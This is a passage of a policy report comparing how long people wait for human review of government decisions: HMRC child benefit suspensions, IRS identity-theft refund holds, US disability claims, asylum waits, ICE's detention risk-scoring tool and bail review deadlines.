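A pound in one column is not worth the same as a pound in the other. Under hold first, an eligible family would still get its £117 later, so the harm to it is being without the money for a month. HMRC can try to recover what it paid to an ineligible family, but may not succeed. If it recovered nothing, then with the first rollout's mix of eligible and ineligible families, immediate suspension was worthwhile only if withholding £1 from an eligible family for a month did less than 64p of harm. That harm is a few pence for a family with savings, but can be more than £1 for one that falls behind on the rent. HMRC had no information on how many families were in each position.

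On this comparison alone, stopping the money first is defensible, at least with the pilot's mix of cases, but the argument for it looks much weaker next to the total savings. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £252,000 per 100 enquiries. Paying the 38 ineligible families for an extra month would have cost £4,450, less than 2% of that. Even if HMRC's estimate is five times too high, the extra month would have cost less than a tenth of the savings. Nearly all of the public benefit comes from ending claims that might have run for years, and HMRC makes those savings whether it stops paying in the first week or the fifth.

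HMRC's other argument, that suspension prompts people to reply, also applies under the new order, because people who ignore the letter still face suspension. HMRC expects to suspend payments only to them, typically for up to five weeks before it ends the claim, so a family that replies promptly should not lose any payments.

A month may be too short for some eligible families. The Detail quotes an adviser who warned HMRC that its letters can take weeks to arrive. Parents who get the letter late or have moved house within the UK may first hear of the enquiry when the money stops. Under the new process, HMRC suspends payments if the claimant does nothing, whereas a hold in Brazil's Pix system ends if the bank's analyst does nothing. Whether an eligible family keeps its payments therefore depends on the post and on how easy the form is. HMRC now asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four,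 and claimants have been able to send it online since April 2026.

By July 27, 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Under the old process, most of the other 3,450 families would have been without child benefit. Under the new order, HMRC keeps paying those who replied until it has read their evidence, so a backlog costs public money and HMRC has a reason to clear it. HMRC opened only 50 to 100 cases a week in the spring and probably sent most of the letters shortly before July 27, so the backlog may not mean that HMRC is slow. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, and if the 2025 pattern repeats, that share will rise as the deadlines pass.

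Marks expects the program to save less than the £350 million the government first announced. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is working with the Home Office to extend the search period for travel records. HMRC promises not to open an enquiry if the absence came before the family's claim, a rule that would have spared some of the parents caught in 2025. Marks has accepted all of the NAO's recommendations, including one to monitor claimants' experience as well as savings. His September update to the committee gives the number of enquiries opened and closed and the share found ineligible, but no waiting times.

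## American tax refunds held for identity checks

Identity thieves file tax returns in other people's names and collect the refunds. To stop them, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, holds suspicious refunds until it knows who filed. The IRS holds back a single payment, whereas HMRC stopped a regular benefit before asking families any questions. Refunds averaged $3,275 in early 2026, and many households need them for rent or medical bills. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) gives the fullest account of the delays. The service is an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers with problems, and its head, the National Taxpayer Advocate Erin Collins, reports to Congress twice a year.

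### A queue for suspects and a queue for victims

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, describes how the IRS holds refunds for identity checks in *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026). In the 2025 filing season, the months up to mid-April when most Americans file, the IRS ran 76 identity theft filters. When a filter flags a return, the IRS compares it with data it already has and releases it if the data confirm who filed. Otherwise it sends the taxpayer one letter asking her to prove her identity and confirm what is on the return. She gets no refund until she does both.

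The second queue is for people whose identity a thief has already used to file a tax return. When the victim files electronically, the IRS rejects the return because it already has one under the same Social Security number. The victim must then file on paper with an affidavit, and the Identity Theft Victim Assistance unit works out which return is the victim's. Until it decides, the victim gets no refund and may face mistaken tax bills or debt collection.

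The identity-check queue is much larger and usually much faster. By April 18, 2026, the filters had flagged 2.6 million returns that year:

| Outcome by April 18, 2026 | Returns |
|---|---|
| Released after the taxpayer proved her identity | 887,000 |
| Released on the IRS's own records | 269,000 |
| Confirmed as identity theft | 59,000 |
| Still undecided | about 1.4 million |

Identity checks are one of several reasons for late refunds. The IRS suspended more than 14 million individual returns in the 2026 season, most of them without serious delay. About 1.1 million taxpayers got their refunds later than the normal three weeks for an electronic return or six for a paper one. They waited about 5.5 weeks on average, a figure that excludes people whose refunds had not yet arrived. The IRS gives no separate figure for identity checks.

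### Half of the flagged returns are genuine

From 2018 to 2022, an average of 59% of the returns that the filters flagged were legitimate, according to TIGTA. The share fell to 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2024. In 2024 the filters flagged 2.4 million legitimate returns, about 1.4% of all returns filed.

The 52% may understate how many flagged returns were legitimate. Of the 4.4 million returns flagged in 2024, the IRS had confirmed only 185,000 as identity theft by late December. About 1.8 million others were neither clearly legitimate nor confirmed as theft. Many of these were probably fraudulent, since thieves have little reason to answer the IRS's letter. But Bloomberg Law's *Thousands of IRS Refunds Stuck in Backlog Over ID Theft Concerns* (2025) describes an IRS study of tax year 2020 that found almost 50,000 legitimate claims frozen because nobody had replied.

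The extra returns flagged by a wider filter can also be legitimate more often than its average error rate suggests. In 2024 the IRS widened its filters to cover a type of return that it had partly excluded before (TIGTA does not name the type). Flags for that type rose from 78,000 to 263,000, and the share that were legitimate rose from 22% to 50%. About 114,000 of the 185,000 extra flags, or 62%, therefore fell on legitimate taxpayers.

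Better filters may not have shortened the wait, because the IRS publishes no average for the whole identity check and so the effect is unclear. The best sign of progress is the number of returns it released by checking its own records, without the taxpayers having to do anything. That number rose from 24,000 by mid-April 2025 to 269,000 a year later. HMRC made the mistake of moving the same kind of check to after people had joined its queue.

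### Getting through on the telephone

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that in 2023 and 2024 the IRS took 13 days on average to process a return after the taxpayer had proved her identity. TIGTA did not examine how long it took people to prove their identity. In 2025 the Taxpayer Advocate Service reported that flagged returns usually took several months to resolve, so most of the wait probably comes before identity is proved.

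Refunds are delayed partly because taxpayers have trouble reaching the IRS by phone. The agency's most common identity-check letter lets people prove their identity online or by phone, another gives them a phone number, and a rarely used one requires an office visit. In the 2026 filing season, the identity-check line received 2.4 million calls, and staff answered about 459,000 of them, or 19%. If every call had the same chance of being answered, a taxpayer would have needed about five calls on average to get through. Callers who got through waited an average of 20 minutes.

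IRS managers told TIGTA that most people prove their identity online. The figures are consistent with this, since at least 428,000 of the 887,000 taxpayers who proved their identity must have done so some way other than by phone, even if every answered call had cleared a return. People who depend on the phone are more likely to be elderly or disabled, to speak limited English or to lack reliable internet. Their access to review depends on how many staff answer calls, and a better filter or faster processing afterwards does little to help them.

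More phone staff would mean fewer people working on case files. In the 2023 season, the IRS set such a high service target for its main lines that staff spent up to 34% of their time waiting for calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026) estimates that they could have closed over 1.5 million more cases in those hours. Short waits require some idle time, as the queue formula predicts, but much less of it would be wasted if staff could work on files between calls. The IRS's systems make that difficult. For 2026, the IRS lowered its target, and idle time fell from over a million hours to about 333,000. The target did not cover the identity-check line, so lowering it does not explain why that line was so hard to reach.

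### About 20 months for victims

In 2024, the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* repeated Collins's description of the victims' delays as "unconscionable". The delays have shortened only slightly since then. The 2025 row below comes from the service's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues MidYear Report to Congress*.

| | Average time to resolve a case | Cases pending |
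|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | About 19 months | 484,000 |
| April 2024 | More than 22 months | About 500,000 |
| April 2025 | About 20 months | 387,000 |
| April 2026 | About 20 months | More than 500,000 |

Among cases the IRS has closed, the average wait fell from 676 days in the 2024 fiscal year to 630 in 2025 and 600 in the first seven months of 2026. But the backlog grew by about 30% between April 2025 and April 2026, so people who joined the queue in spring 2026 may wait longer than those whose cases were recently closed.

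Collins had set a goal of 120 days by the end of 2025 and 90 days or less by the end of 2026, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress*. In January 2026 she repeated her recommendation that the IRS keep the victims' unit working only on identity theft cases until the average falls to 90 days. The unit had the equivalent of 1,321 full-time staff that February, and it spent 15% of its filing-season hours answering phones.

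Little's law can be used to estimate how much taking staff off the phones would help. With 500,000 cases pending and a 600-day wait, about 830 cases enter and leave the queue each day. At that rate, the queue would have to shrink to about 75,000 cases for the average wait to reach the 90-day target. Keeping staff off the phones all year would give them about 18% more time for cases, enough to close roughly 150 more a day. Shrinking the queue by the necessary 425,000 cases would then take about eight years. The estimate is rough because the queue is growing, but reaching the target would also require more staff or a faster way of working.

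Collins does not know whether the delays come from too few staff or from an inefficient process. The IRS plans to spread the cases among its general customer service staff instead of leaving them to a specialist unit. When it did this before, cases passed from one office to another while victims waited.

### The fraud that the checks stop

TIGTA credits the identity theft filters with stopping $7 billion in fraudulent refunds in 2024 and the first eleven months of 2025. In 2024 they stopped $4.2 billion, or about $1,750 for each of the 2.4 million legitimate returns they flagged. If the IRS would otherwise have paid that money and recovered none of it, the checks were worthwhile as long as the average delay did less than $1,750 of harm. A delay of a few weeks probably does much less harm than that to most people.

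The IRS also argues that the checks protect taxpayers. Its managers told TIGTA that proving one's identity is a burden, but a smaller one than dealing with a fraudulent return after the IRS has accepted it. If each theft caught in 2024 would otherwise have left a victim waiting 600 days, the filters saved about 111 million days of waiting, or 46 days for each of the 2.4 million legitimate taxpayers they flagged. The filters therefore reduced the total wait if the average identity check took less than 46 days, and increased it if the average check took several months. This calculation overstates the time saved, because some stolen identities belong to people who were not expecting a refund.

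This argument for strict filters weakens as the IRS resolves victims' cases faster. If it resolved them in 90 days, the break-even delay would fall from 46 days to about seven, and the case for holding so many legitimate refunds would rest almost entirely on the money saved.

### What interest on a late refund covers

Of the identity theft victims whose cases the IRS resolved in the 2023 fiscal year, 69% had incomes at or below 250% of the federal poverty level, which was about $36,000 for a single person. Most of those who wait therefore have little money to fall back on. Many also qualify for refundable credits, which pay money even to people who owe no tax, so the refund can be a large part of their yearly income. The figure doesn't prove that thieves or the IRS single out poorer people, because many American taxpayers earn less than that.

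The IRS pays interest on late refunds, but generally not on those it issues within 45 days of the filing deadline. Someone who files in early February and gets her refund in mid-May has waited over three months and receives no interest.

A victim who waits 20 months receives interest, at a rate that changes every quarter. At 7% a year, for example, compounded daily, the average refund of $3,275 would earn about $405. Whether that makes up for the delay depends on what she would have done with the money. The table assumes that a borrower pays only the interest each month until the refund arrives.

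| Without the $3,275 for 20 months, the household | Cost of the delay | After $405 in interest |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 4% interest in a savings account | $218 | $187 better off |
| Carries a credit card debt at 24% | $1,310 | $905 worse off |
| Takes out a loan at 36% | $1,965 | $1,560 worse off |

After the same payment, a saver comes out slightly ahead, while the household with the most expensive loan loses almost half of its refund. A single interest rate therefore gives the right cost of the delay only for people who can borrow and save at about that rate. It also leaves out what can happen to people who can't borrow at all, such as eviction or the lasting harm that economists have tried to measure among disability applicants.

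### Moving hardship cases forward

A taxpayer in financial trouble can ask the Taxpayer Advocate Service to take up her case with the IRS. If the IRS doesn't act and she faces "significant hardship", US law lets the Advocate order it to take steps within its powers. The Advocate's help gets her a faster decision, but she still has to show that the return is hers.

The law counts a delay of more than 30 days as significant hardship. Nearly all identity theft victims in the queue meet that test, so the IRS cannot use it to decide whose case to handle first. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants the IRS to set clear hardship criteria for these victims, identify hardship cases early and, where appropriate, speed up their refunds.

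If the IRS resolved the neediest 10% of cases in 90 days with the same staff, the average wait for everyone else would rise from 600 days to about 657. This is worthwhile if a day of waiting does much more harm to the neediest group. Prioritizing the 69% with low incomes would work less well, because they would still wait more than a year on average even if the other 31% waited three years.

The criteria would therefore have to be narrower than low income. Applications are a poor way to find the neediest, because the people who know that the Advocate exists are not necessarily the ones in most trouble. The IRS could start with its own records. Unlike HMRC, which did not know which families could manage without the money, it has income and number of children from earlier returns.

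## What slow decisions did to disability applicants

People who wait longer for a decision often differ from people who wait less, so it is hard to tell what harm the wait itself did. The best evidence comes from Social Security Disability Insurance, the US program for people who can no longer work because of illness or injury. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2017) studied about a million adults who received a first decision in 2005.

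These applicants wait even if no software flags them, because every claim goes to an examiner in a state office. They receive no benefits until someone approves the claim. During the study period, applicants who earned more than about $1,000 a month while waiting also risked denial for having shown that they could work.

Examiners took about three months on average and approved 36% of claims. Of the people they turned down, 64% appealed or applied again, and 70% of those eventually got benefits. Their claims took almost 28 months in total. Many stayed out of work until the process ended. Among people finally denied in 2005, the share with substantial earnings rose by 11 percentage points in 2006. Among those finally denied in 2006, it rose by only 4.4 points that year and by 10 points in 2007.

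### Tracing lost work to the wait

Examiners approve the sickest applicants fastest, and these are the people least likely to work again. Simply comparing long and short waits would therefore hide some of the harm. Autor and colleagues avoided this problem in four steps:

1. They used the fact that state offices assign claims to examiners more or less at random, apart from a few details such as the type of illness.
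2. For each applicant, they calculated how long her examiner took on average with everyone else's claims.
3. They used tax records to compare the later work of people who had fast and slow examiners.
4. They divided the difference in later work by the difference in how long people had actually waited.

Applicants were assigned to examiners by chance, as defendants are to judges in research on pretrial detention. Among people approved at the first decision, having an examiner who was a month slower on average lengthened the wait by about 0.6 months. Three years later, these applicants were 0.23 percentage points less likely to earn at least $1,000 in a year. That works out to about 0.39 points for each month of waiting, twice the figure from a simple comparison.

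The table shows the effect of one more month of waiting on the share of people who earn at least $1,000 a year. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| | Three years later | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at the first decision | −0.39 points | −0.33 points |
| All applicants | −0.31 points | −0.12 points* |
| All applicants, higher earlier earnings | −0.45 points | −0.38 points |
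| All applicants, lower earlier earnings | −0.19 points* | +0.12 points* |

If 256 approved applicants each waited another month, about one fewer of them would be working three years later. For all applicants, the paper's estimate of the total loss in employment is 4.2 percentage points, which is the monthly effect multiplied by the average total wait of 13.5 months. That loss equals 19% of the share who were actually working three years later (22.4%). The estimate assumes that every month of waiting does the same harm. The data can't confirm this, because fast and slow examiners (the 10th and 90th percentiles) differed by only 1.9 months.

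The study also separates the effect of the wait from the effect of the decision, using the fact that some examiners approve more claims than others. Among people whose outcome depended on which examiner they got, receiving benefits lowered employment three years later by 46 points. A calculation that ignores waiting gives only 32 points, because denied applicants spend longer out of work while they appeal and so look less able to work than they were when they applied. These estimates can't be used to tell which decisions were wrong.

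### Does a slow examiner differ only in speed?

The method fails if slow examiners also affect applicants in some other way, such as by approving fewer people. Autor and colleagues found almost no correlation between an examiner's speed and approval rate, and applicants with slow examiners were no more likely to appeal or to end up with benefits. After the researchers accounted for how offices distribute claims, an applicant's age and earlier earnings did not predict the examiner's speed either.

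The one gap in these checks is that a slow, careful examiner could approve as many people as a fast one but choose sicker people, who would work less afterwards for reasons unrelated to the wait.

A program rule helps to test whether the delay itself causes the loss. Benefits, and the trial period in which people can work without losing them, cannot start until five months after the disability began. A slow decision within those five months doesn't keep anyone out of work for longer, so it should do no harm. If slow examiners instead chose sicker people, the loss should appear in those months too. Autor and colleagues found a loss of 0.07 points per month of delay within the five months, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.46 points per month after them. This supports their explanation, but the first estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be as large as 0.4 points.

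### Deaths and bankruptcies during the wait

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 109,725 people who died while waiting for a final decision on their disability appeals between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, about 1.2% of those who appealed (*Social Security Disability*, 2020). From 2014 to 2019, about 48,000 people, or 1.3%, filed for bankruptcy while waiting. The counts include applicants for Supplemental Security Income, the disability program for people with low incomes and few assets.

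These numbers show how many people died or went bankrupt while waiting, but not whether the wait was the cause. GAO had no information on causes of death and did not examine why people went bankrupt. Disability applicants are often seriously ill. Government actuaries found that people waiting for a hearing died at about 2.5 times the rate of the general population, adjusted for age and sex, but at a quarter of the rate of people approved early, who tend to be sicker.

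A longer wait also raises the number of applicants who die before a decision, even if waiting harms nobody, because more people die of other causes in the meantime. Among people who claimed in 2011, the median wait was 572 days and 1.04% died before a final decision. For 2015 claimants, the figures were 839 days and 1.57%. The wait grew by 47% and the share who died by 51%, roughly as expected if the daily risk of death had stayed the same.

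In the same six years, about 45,000 applicants went bankrupt before filing a claim and 90,000 after their final decision. Without knowing how much time people spent at each stage, we also can't tell whether the risk of bankruptcy was higher during the wait. Comparing fast and slow examiners could help answer this. It could also show whether delay leads to deaths, but Autor and colleagues assumed without testing that it doesn't.

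The counts still help measure how often benefits came too late. About 21,400 of the people who went bankrupt while waiting (44.6%) were later approved. Some may have become eligible only because their health got worse during the appeal, since applicants can submit new evidence at every stage.

### Asylum seekers who waited for an answer

Hainmueller, Hangartner and Lawrence (2016), in *When lives are put on hold*, studied refugees who applied for asylum in Switzerland between 1994 and 2004. The refugees waited 665 days on average, according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Lives on Hold*. The researchers could not rely on random assignment to officials, so they compared refugees who were alike in week of entry, country of origin, canton and other characteristics, and treated the remaining differences in waiting time as chance.

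Among refugees in Switzerland, each extra year of waiting for an asylum decision lowered later employment by 4 to 5 percentage points, or 16% to 23% of the average rate. The monthly effect, 0.33 to 0.42 points, is close to the disability estimates. The Swiss result is less certain, because the refugees who waited longest may have had worse job prospects for reasons the records don't show. *Shorter asylum procedures reduce unemployment* (2016), a press release on the study, roughly estimates that shortening the wait by 66 days would gain more than 5 million Swiss francs through lower welfare spending and higher tax revenue.

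Part of the loss from a late decision comes only from starting work later. If two refugees apply on the same day and one gets her permit a month after the other, she has had one month less to build a career when researchers compare them four years later. She would probably earn less even if the wait did not damage her health or skills.

Åslund, Engdahl and Rosenqvist (2022), in *Limbo or leverage?*, separated the loss from a late start from the effect of waiting itself. They studied Sweden, where a surge in asylum applications in 2014 more than doubled a typical wait of 180 days. Each extra month lowered total earnings over the four years after the application by 2.3%. But when compared at the same length of time after the decision, people who had waited longer did slightly better, and the study found no rise in psychiatric prescriptions or hospital stays. In Denmark, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues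 (2018), in *An estimate of the effect of waiting time in the Danish asylum system*, put the loss from a late start at about 3 percentage points of employment per year, with signs that waiting itself had a small positive effect.

The Swiss researchers found a loss even when they counted from the decision, so the findings from the two countries conflict on whether waiting does lasting damage. Sweden lets asylum seekers work and offers them some language training, which may explain part of the difference, though official figures for 2015 show only 494 of them with jobs. The evidence that work bans do damage is stronger. Marbach, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2018), in *The long-term impact of employment bans on the economic integration of refugees*, found that seven more months of a ban in Germany lowered employment by about 20 percentage points five years later, a gap that took up to ten years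 to close. American disability applicants are in a similar position, because substantial earnings can cause their claims to fail.

### What one more day costs

In 2005, a first disability decision took about 110 days from application. The Social Security Administration reports an average of 195 days so far in fiscal year 2026, down from 232 the year before. Reconsideration, the next stage, takes about six months, according to AARP, an organization for older Americans. Hearings take another 266 days, down from 357 in 2024. Someone who needs all three stages therefore waits about 640 days, plus the time it takes to file each appeal. The backlog of first claims fell from 1.27 million to 853,000, according to NTD's *Social Security Cuts Phone Wait Times From 42 Minutes to 7 Minutes* (2026), so new applicants may wait less than these averages suggest.

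Autor and colleagues estimated that, among people approved at the first decision, each extra month of waiting lowered annual earnings by $126 three years later and by $91 six years later, although the second figure could be due to chance. If the loss was about $110 in each of the six years, a month of delay cost $660, or $22 a day in 2008 dollars. At that rate, the extra 85 days that people now wait for a first decision would cost each person about $1,900. This is only a rough guide, because applicants and jobs have changed since 2005.

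This figure would be a poor measure of the harm of waiting if applied to everyone. Only about 10% of the approved applicants were working three years later. Someone too ill to work again loses no earnings because of a delay, but she may be unable to pay for food or medicine while she waits. For applicants with low earlier earnings, the study found no clear effect on later work. An agency that used lost earnings alone to decide whose claim to handle first would put these people at the back of the queue, although they are probably the least able to manage without the money. The study also excluded terminally ill applicants, because offices handle their claims separately.

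Lost earnings also don't measure distress. In *The Past, the Present, and the Future*, a study based on interviews with refugees, a Syrian man describes getting up, drinking coffee and waiting all day until it is time to sleep. He feared a refusal, and the uncertainty reminded him of his time in Greece while he was fleeing. The Swedish study would capture such distress only if it led to a prescription or a hospital stay.

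### Paying likely cases early

The Social Security Administration already shortens the wait for some applicants. Its Compassionate Allowances program speeds up claims for a list of severe conditions, including some cancers. The agency also uses a computer model to flag claims for faster handling when they are likely to succeed and their medical evidence is easy to get. These claims are quick to decide, so handling them first also lowers the average wait across all applicants.

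Hearing offices flag "critical" cases, such as those of people who are terminally ill or have no food or shelter. A later GAO report, also titled *Social Security Disability*, compares waits by when offices added the flag. A flag added after a year can shorten only the rest of the wait.

Under SSI, the agency can make presumptive payments to an applicant for up to six months before it decides her claim if her condition makes approval very likely, as with the amputation of a leg at the hip. If the examiner later finds that she is not disabled, she keeps the money, but she may have to repay it if she was ineligible for another reason, such as having too much income. These payments are a narrow exception, and the courts decide whether applicants have a wider right to payment before a hearing.

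Suppose the agency pays 100 applicants $900 a month for six months, and ten of the claims later fail. The public loses $54,000, and the other 90 applicants get $486,000 sooner. The payments are worthwhile if getting a dollar early is worth more than 11 cents to these applicants. GAO found that 49% of claims succeeded on appeal. At that rate, getting a dollar early would have to be worth about $1.04. It might be worth that much to someone facing eviction, but probably not to most applicants.

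Presumptive payments would not prevent most of the lost work that Autor and colleagues measured, because applicants who earn too much would still risk denial. Autor and colleagues suggest that letting people work more while their claims are being decided might help their later employment more than easing the rules once they have benefits. But examiners use earnings as evidence of whether someone can work, so a looser limit would make some claims harder to judge.

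## Detention while a human decision is pending

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, often holds people in county jails until a judge sees them, even though their cases are civil. Since 2013, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment to score how likely each person is to flee or endanger the public. The software then recommends detention or release while the case goes on.

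The fullest record of the tool comes from Velesaca v. Decker, a class action against ICE's New York office. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, filed it in February 2020. Judge Hellerstein set out the evidence in his *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2020).

### How ICE changed the tool

The tool adds up points for facts about a person and produces a recommendation, and an ICE supervisor makes the final decision. ICE has twice reduced the number of recommendations the tool can make.

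| | Recommendations the tool could make |
|---|---|
| From 2013 | Release without payment, release on bond, detention without bond, or leave it to a supervisor |
| From about 2015 | Release without payment, detention without bond, or leave it to a supervisor |
| From June 2017 | Detention without bond, or leave it to a supervisor |

A bond is a sum of at least $1,500 that secures a person's release. From June 2017 the tool could still defer a doubtful case to a person but could no longer recommend releasing anyone. ICE told its field offices that recommendations would comply with that year's executive orders on immigration enforcement.

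ICE also changed the scoring, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction*). A total of 10 points is enough to put someone in the high-risk group. Before June 2017, people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014 got 14 points, those who had entered unlawfully earlier got none, and those with an unknown entry date got one. Afterwards all of them apparently got 14, so someone who had crossed the border unlawfully decades earlier was high risk for that alone.

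The case of Jose Velesaca, an Ecuadorian who lived in New York with his family, shows the effect. ICE recorded his date of entry as unknown, which would have given him one point under the old scoring and 14 under the new, before the tool counted his two convictions for drunk driving.

### What officers decided

David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analyzed ICE data that the NYCLU obtained by suing the agency. His figures cover the officers' final decisions, not the tool's recommendations.

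| | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13,532 | 6,901 |
| Released without payment | 16% | 1.6% |
| Bond set | 13% | 0.1% |
| Detained without bond | 71% | 98% |
| Cases the tool rated low risk | 874 | 322 |
| Low-risk cases detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

Hausman gives two totals for the second period, 6,788 and 6,901. They differ by 113, the number of people released or offered bond, so the smaller figure is probably the number detained. At the officers' earlier rate, about 2,000 people would have been released or offered bond in those 28 months instead of 113.

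ICE denied that it had a policy of refusing release. It pointed out that 85% of the people its New York office arrested in fiscal year 2019 had a criminal conviction or pending charges, and that more released people nationwide were missing their hearings. Hellerstein replied that these facts could explain a sudden change in 2017 only if the numbers had also changed suddenly then, which ICE had not claimed. Arrests of people without a criminal record had in fact risen.

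The figures don't isolate the effect of the software change, because ICE changed its instructions to officers at about the same time. Officers already detained more than half of the low-risk group when the tool could still recommend release, and ICE argued that officers had increasingly departed from the tool's advice. The new instructions probably mattered more than the software change, which mainly removed a recommendation that officers would have had to override to detain someone.

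### Weeks before a judge

Someone whom ICE refuses to release can ask an immigration judge for bond, but usually not before the first hearing. The waiting times come from Vazquez Perez v. Decker, a separate class action against the same office, which Nathan's *Opinion & Order* (2020) decided.

| First hearings held in | Median wait | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 11 days | Arrest |
| 2017 | 42 days | Arrest |
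| August 2018 | 85 days | Arrest |
| February 2019 | 14 days | Filing of the charges |
| August 2019 | 8 days | Filing of the charges |
| May 2020 | 50 days | Filing of the charges |
| October 2020 | 7 days | Filing of the charges |

The later figures leave out the time ICE took to file charges, which averaged two to three days in 2019 but had been much longer before. In October 2018 the median wait was 58 days measured from filing and 81 days measured from arrest.

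The government blamed the wait on a growing caseload and a lack of staff. Documented's *Only 20% of ICE Detainees Get a Hearing Within 10 Days* also cites clerical errors and cases that officials lost track of. From August 2018, the agency that runs the immigration courts added judges and courtrooms, tracked cases better and set a limit of 21 days from filing, later cut to 17. The wait fell by more than three quarters within months. It rose again when the pandemic left the court with less than half its staff.

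ICE's New York office detained about eight people a day between June 2017 and September 2019. If all of them waited 85 days, Little's law implies that about 680 people would have been in jail at any one time without having seen a judge. With a 16-day wait, the number would have been about 130.

The first hearing often did not settle bond either. Velesaca first saw a judge 25 days after his arrest and had his bond hearing after 34 days, when the judge denied bond because of the drunk driving. Abraham Uzategui, the other named plaintiff, saw a judge after two weeks but was given until the 51st day to prepare a bond application with a lawyer. According to the plaintiffs, judges granted bond to about 40% of the people who got a full hearing. By that figure, the overturn rate was high, but it does not cover people who left the country before anyone reviewed their detention.

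In November 2020 Judge Nathan ruled that the Constitution requires a first hearing within ten days of arrest. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perez v. Decker* traces the limit to Krimstock v. Kelly, an earlier case about cars seized by New York police. The government had objected that a deadline would delay other hearings, but Nathan found no evidence that the shorter waits had done so, according to Documented's *DOJ Appeals Ruling Limiting Immigrant Detentions Without a Court Hearing* (2021). She had already concluded that the law barred her from issuing a class-wide injunction, so she could only declare what the Constitution required. The suit ended in May 2022 with a settlement over legal fees, according to Law360's *Vazquez Perez v. Decker et al*.

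### Three court orders and the same result

In Velesaca, Hellerstein issued a preliminary injunction on March 31, 2020, barring ICE's New York office from applying release policies stricter than those in effect before June 6, 2017. ICE asked him to forbid only blanket refusals made without individual assessment. He called that wording "useless", refused the request, and gave ICE until June 5 to reconsider everyone it still held whose bond request no judge had heard.

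That November, ICE's witness testified that the office had not changed how it made decisions. It still used the altered tool. It had only added a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons, and nobody was assigned to review the worksheets.

The two sides settled in March 2022. For about three years, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022), officers would have to weigh several factors in each case, consider bond or remote monitoring, document their reasoning and report to the plaintiffs' lawyers. Under the settlement, according to Newsday, officers released 0.8% of the people they arrested up to February 2025 and set bond for 0.4%, even fewer than before the lawsuit. Most of that period fell under the Biden administration, so a single president's policy cannot explain the figures, although the mix of people arrested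 may have changed.

In 2025 Hellerstein found ICE in breach of the settlement. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, he ordered ICE to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by one day for each day ICE fails to comply. The case therefore has no end date yet. After five years of litigation, ICE had to keep better records, but the people it arrested in New York were no more likely to be released.

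### Bond hearings since 2025

Until 2025, immigrants who had lived in the United States illegally for years could generally ask a judge for bond. ICE then decided that people in the country illegally were no longer eligible, however long they had lived there. It can still release them on humanitarian or public-interest grounds. The administration argues that a 1996 law makes detention mandatory for anyone who entered illegally.

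The policy denies these people review by a judge and keeps them detained for their whole deportation case, which can take years. Many have sued in federal court instead. CBS News' *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy* describes thousands of such lawsuits, which have drawn prosecutors away from criminal and other civil work. Bond hearings decided the same question with far fewer resources.

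Of the 11 federal appeals courts that have ruled on the Trump administration's mandatory detention policy for immigrants, nine rejected it, while the 5th and 8th circuits upheld it (Associated Press, *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration’s mandatory detention policy for immigrants*, 2026). On October 1, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case of Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha, a Brazilian who had been in the country for about two decades when agents detained him after a traffic stop in Massachusetts. A ruling is expected by the end of June (Korea Times, *US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention*, 2026). The court will also decide whether immigrants with criminal convictions or alleged terrorist ties must get a bond hearing once their detention becomes unreasonably long (Law360, *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens*).

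ICE held about 66,000 people in July 2026 and detained more than 46,000 that month. By Little's law, the average stay would be about 44 days. The true average is shorter if ICE also took in people arrested by other agencies, beyond those 46,000. People who contest their deportation stay much longer than those who accept it.

### Two days for a criminal arrest

American criminal law sets a much shorter limit. In County of Riverside v. McLaughlin (1991), the Supreme Court held that a judge must normally review the grounds for an arrest made without a warrant within 48 hours. The California county had been doing this review at the suspect's first court appearance and did not count weekends or holidays toward its deadline, so someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. To justify a delay beyond 48 hours, the government must prove an emergency or other extraordinary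 circumstance, and a weekend doesn't qualify. Even a shorter delay is unlawful if the police use it to look for evidence to justify the arrest.

The judge reviews only whether the police had probable cause, often on paper and without the suspect present, and does not have to decide on bail. Four justices dissented, including Antonin Scalia, who argued for a limit of 24 hours.

ICE also has 48 hours to decide whether to keep someone in custody, but the person who decides works for the agency that made the arrest. The New York figures show that this review can be of little use. Under the Riverside rule, a judge independent of the police does the review, and the government must justify any delay beyond 48 hours.

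### New Jersey's score for the judge

New Jersey's bail reform, in force since January 2017, nearly abolished money bail and uses risk scores to speed up judges' decisions on release. For each defendant the police take to jail, court staff run the Public Safety Assessment, a tool developed by the Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy. It requires no interview and uses nine facts from the person's age and court record to produce separate scores for the risks of missing court and of a new arrest. A judge must decide on release within 48 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail. If a prosecutor wants to detain someone until trial, the judge holds a separate hearing.

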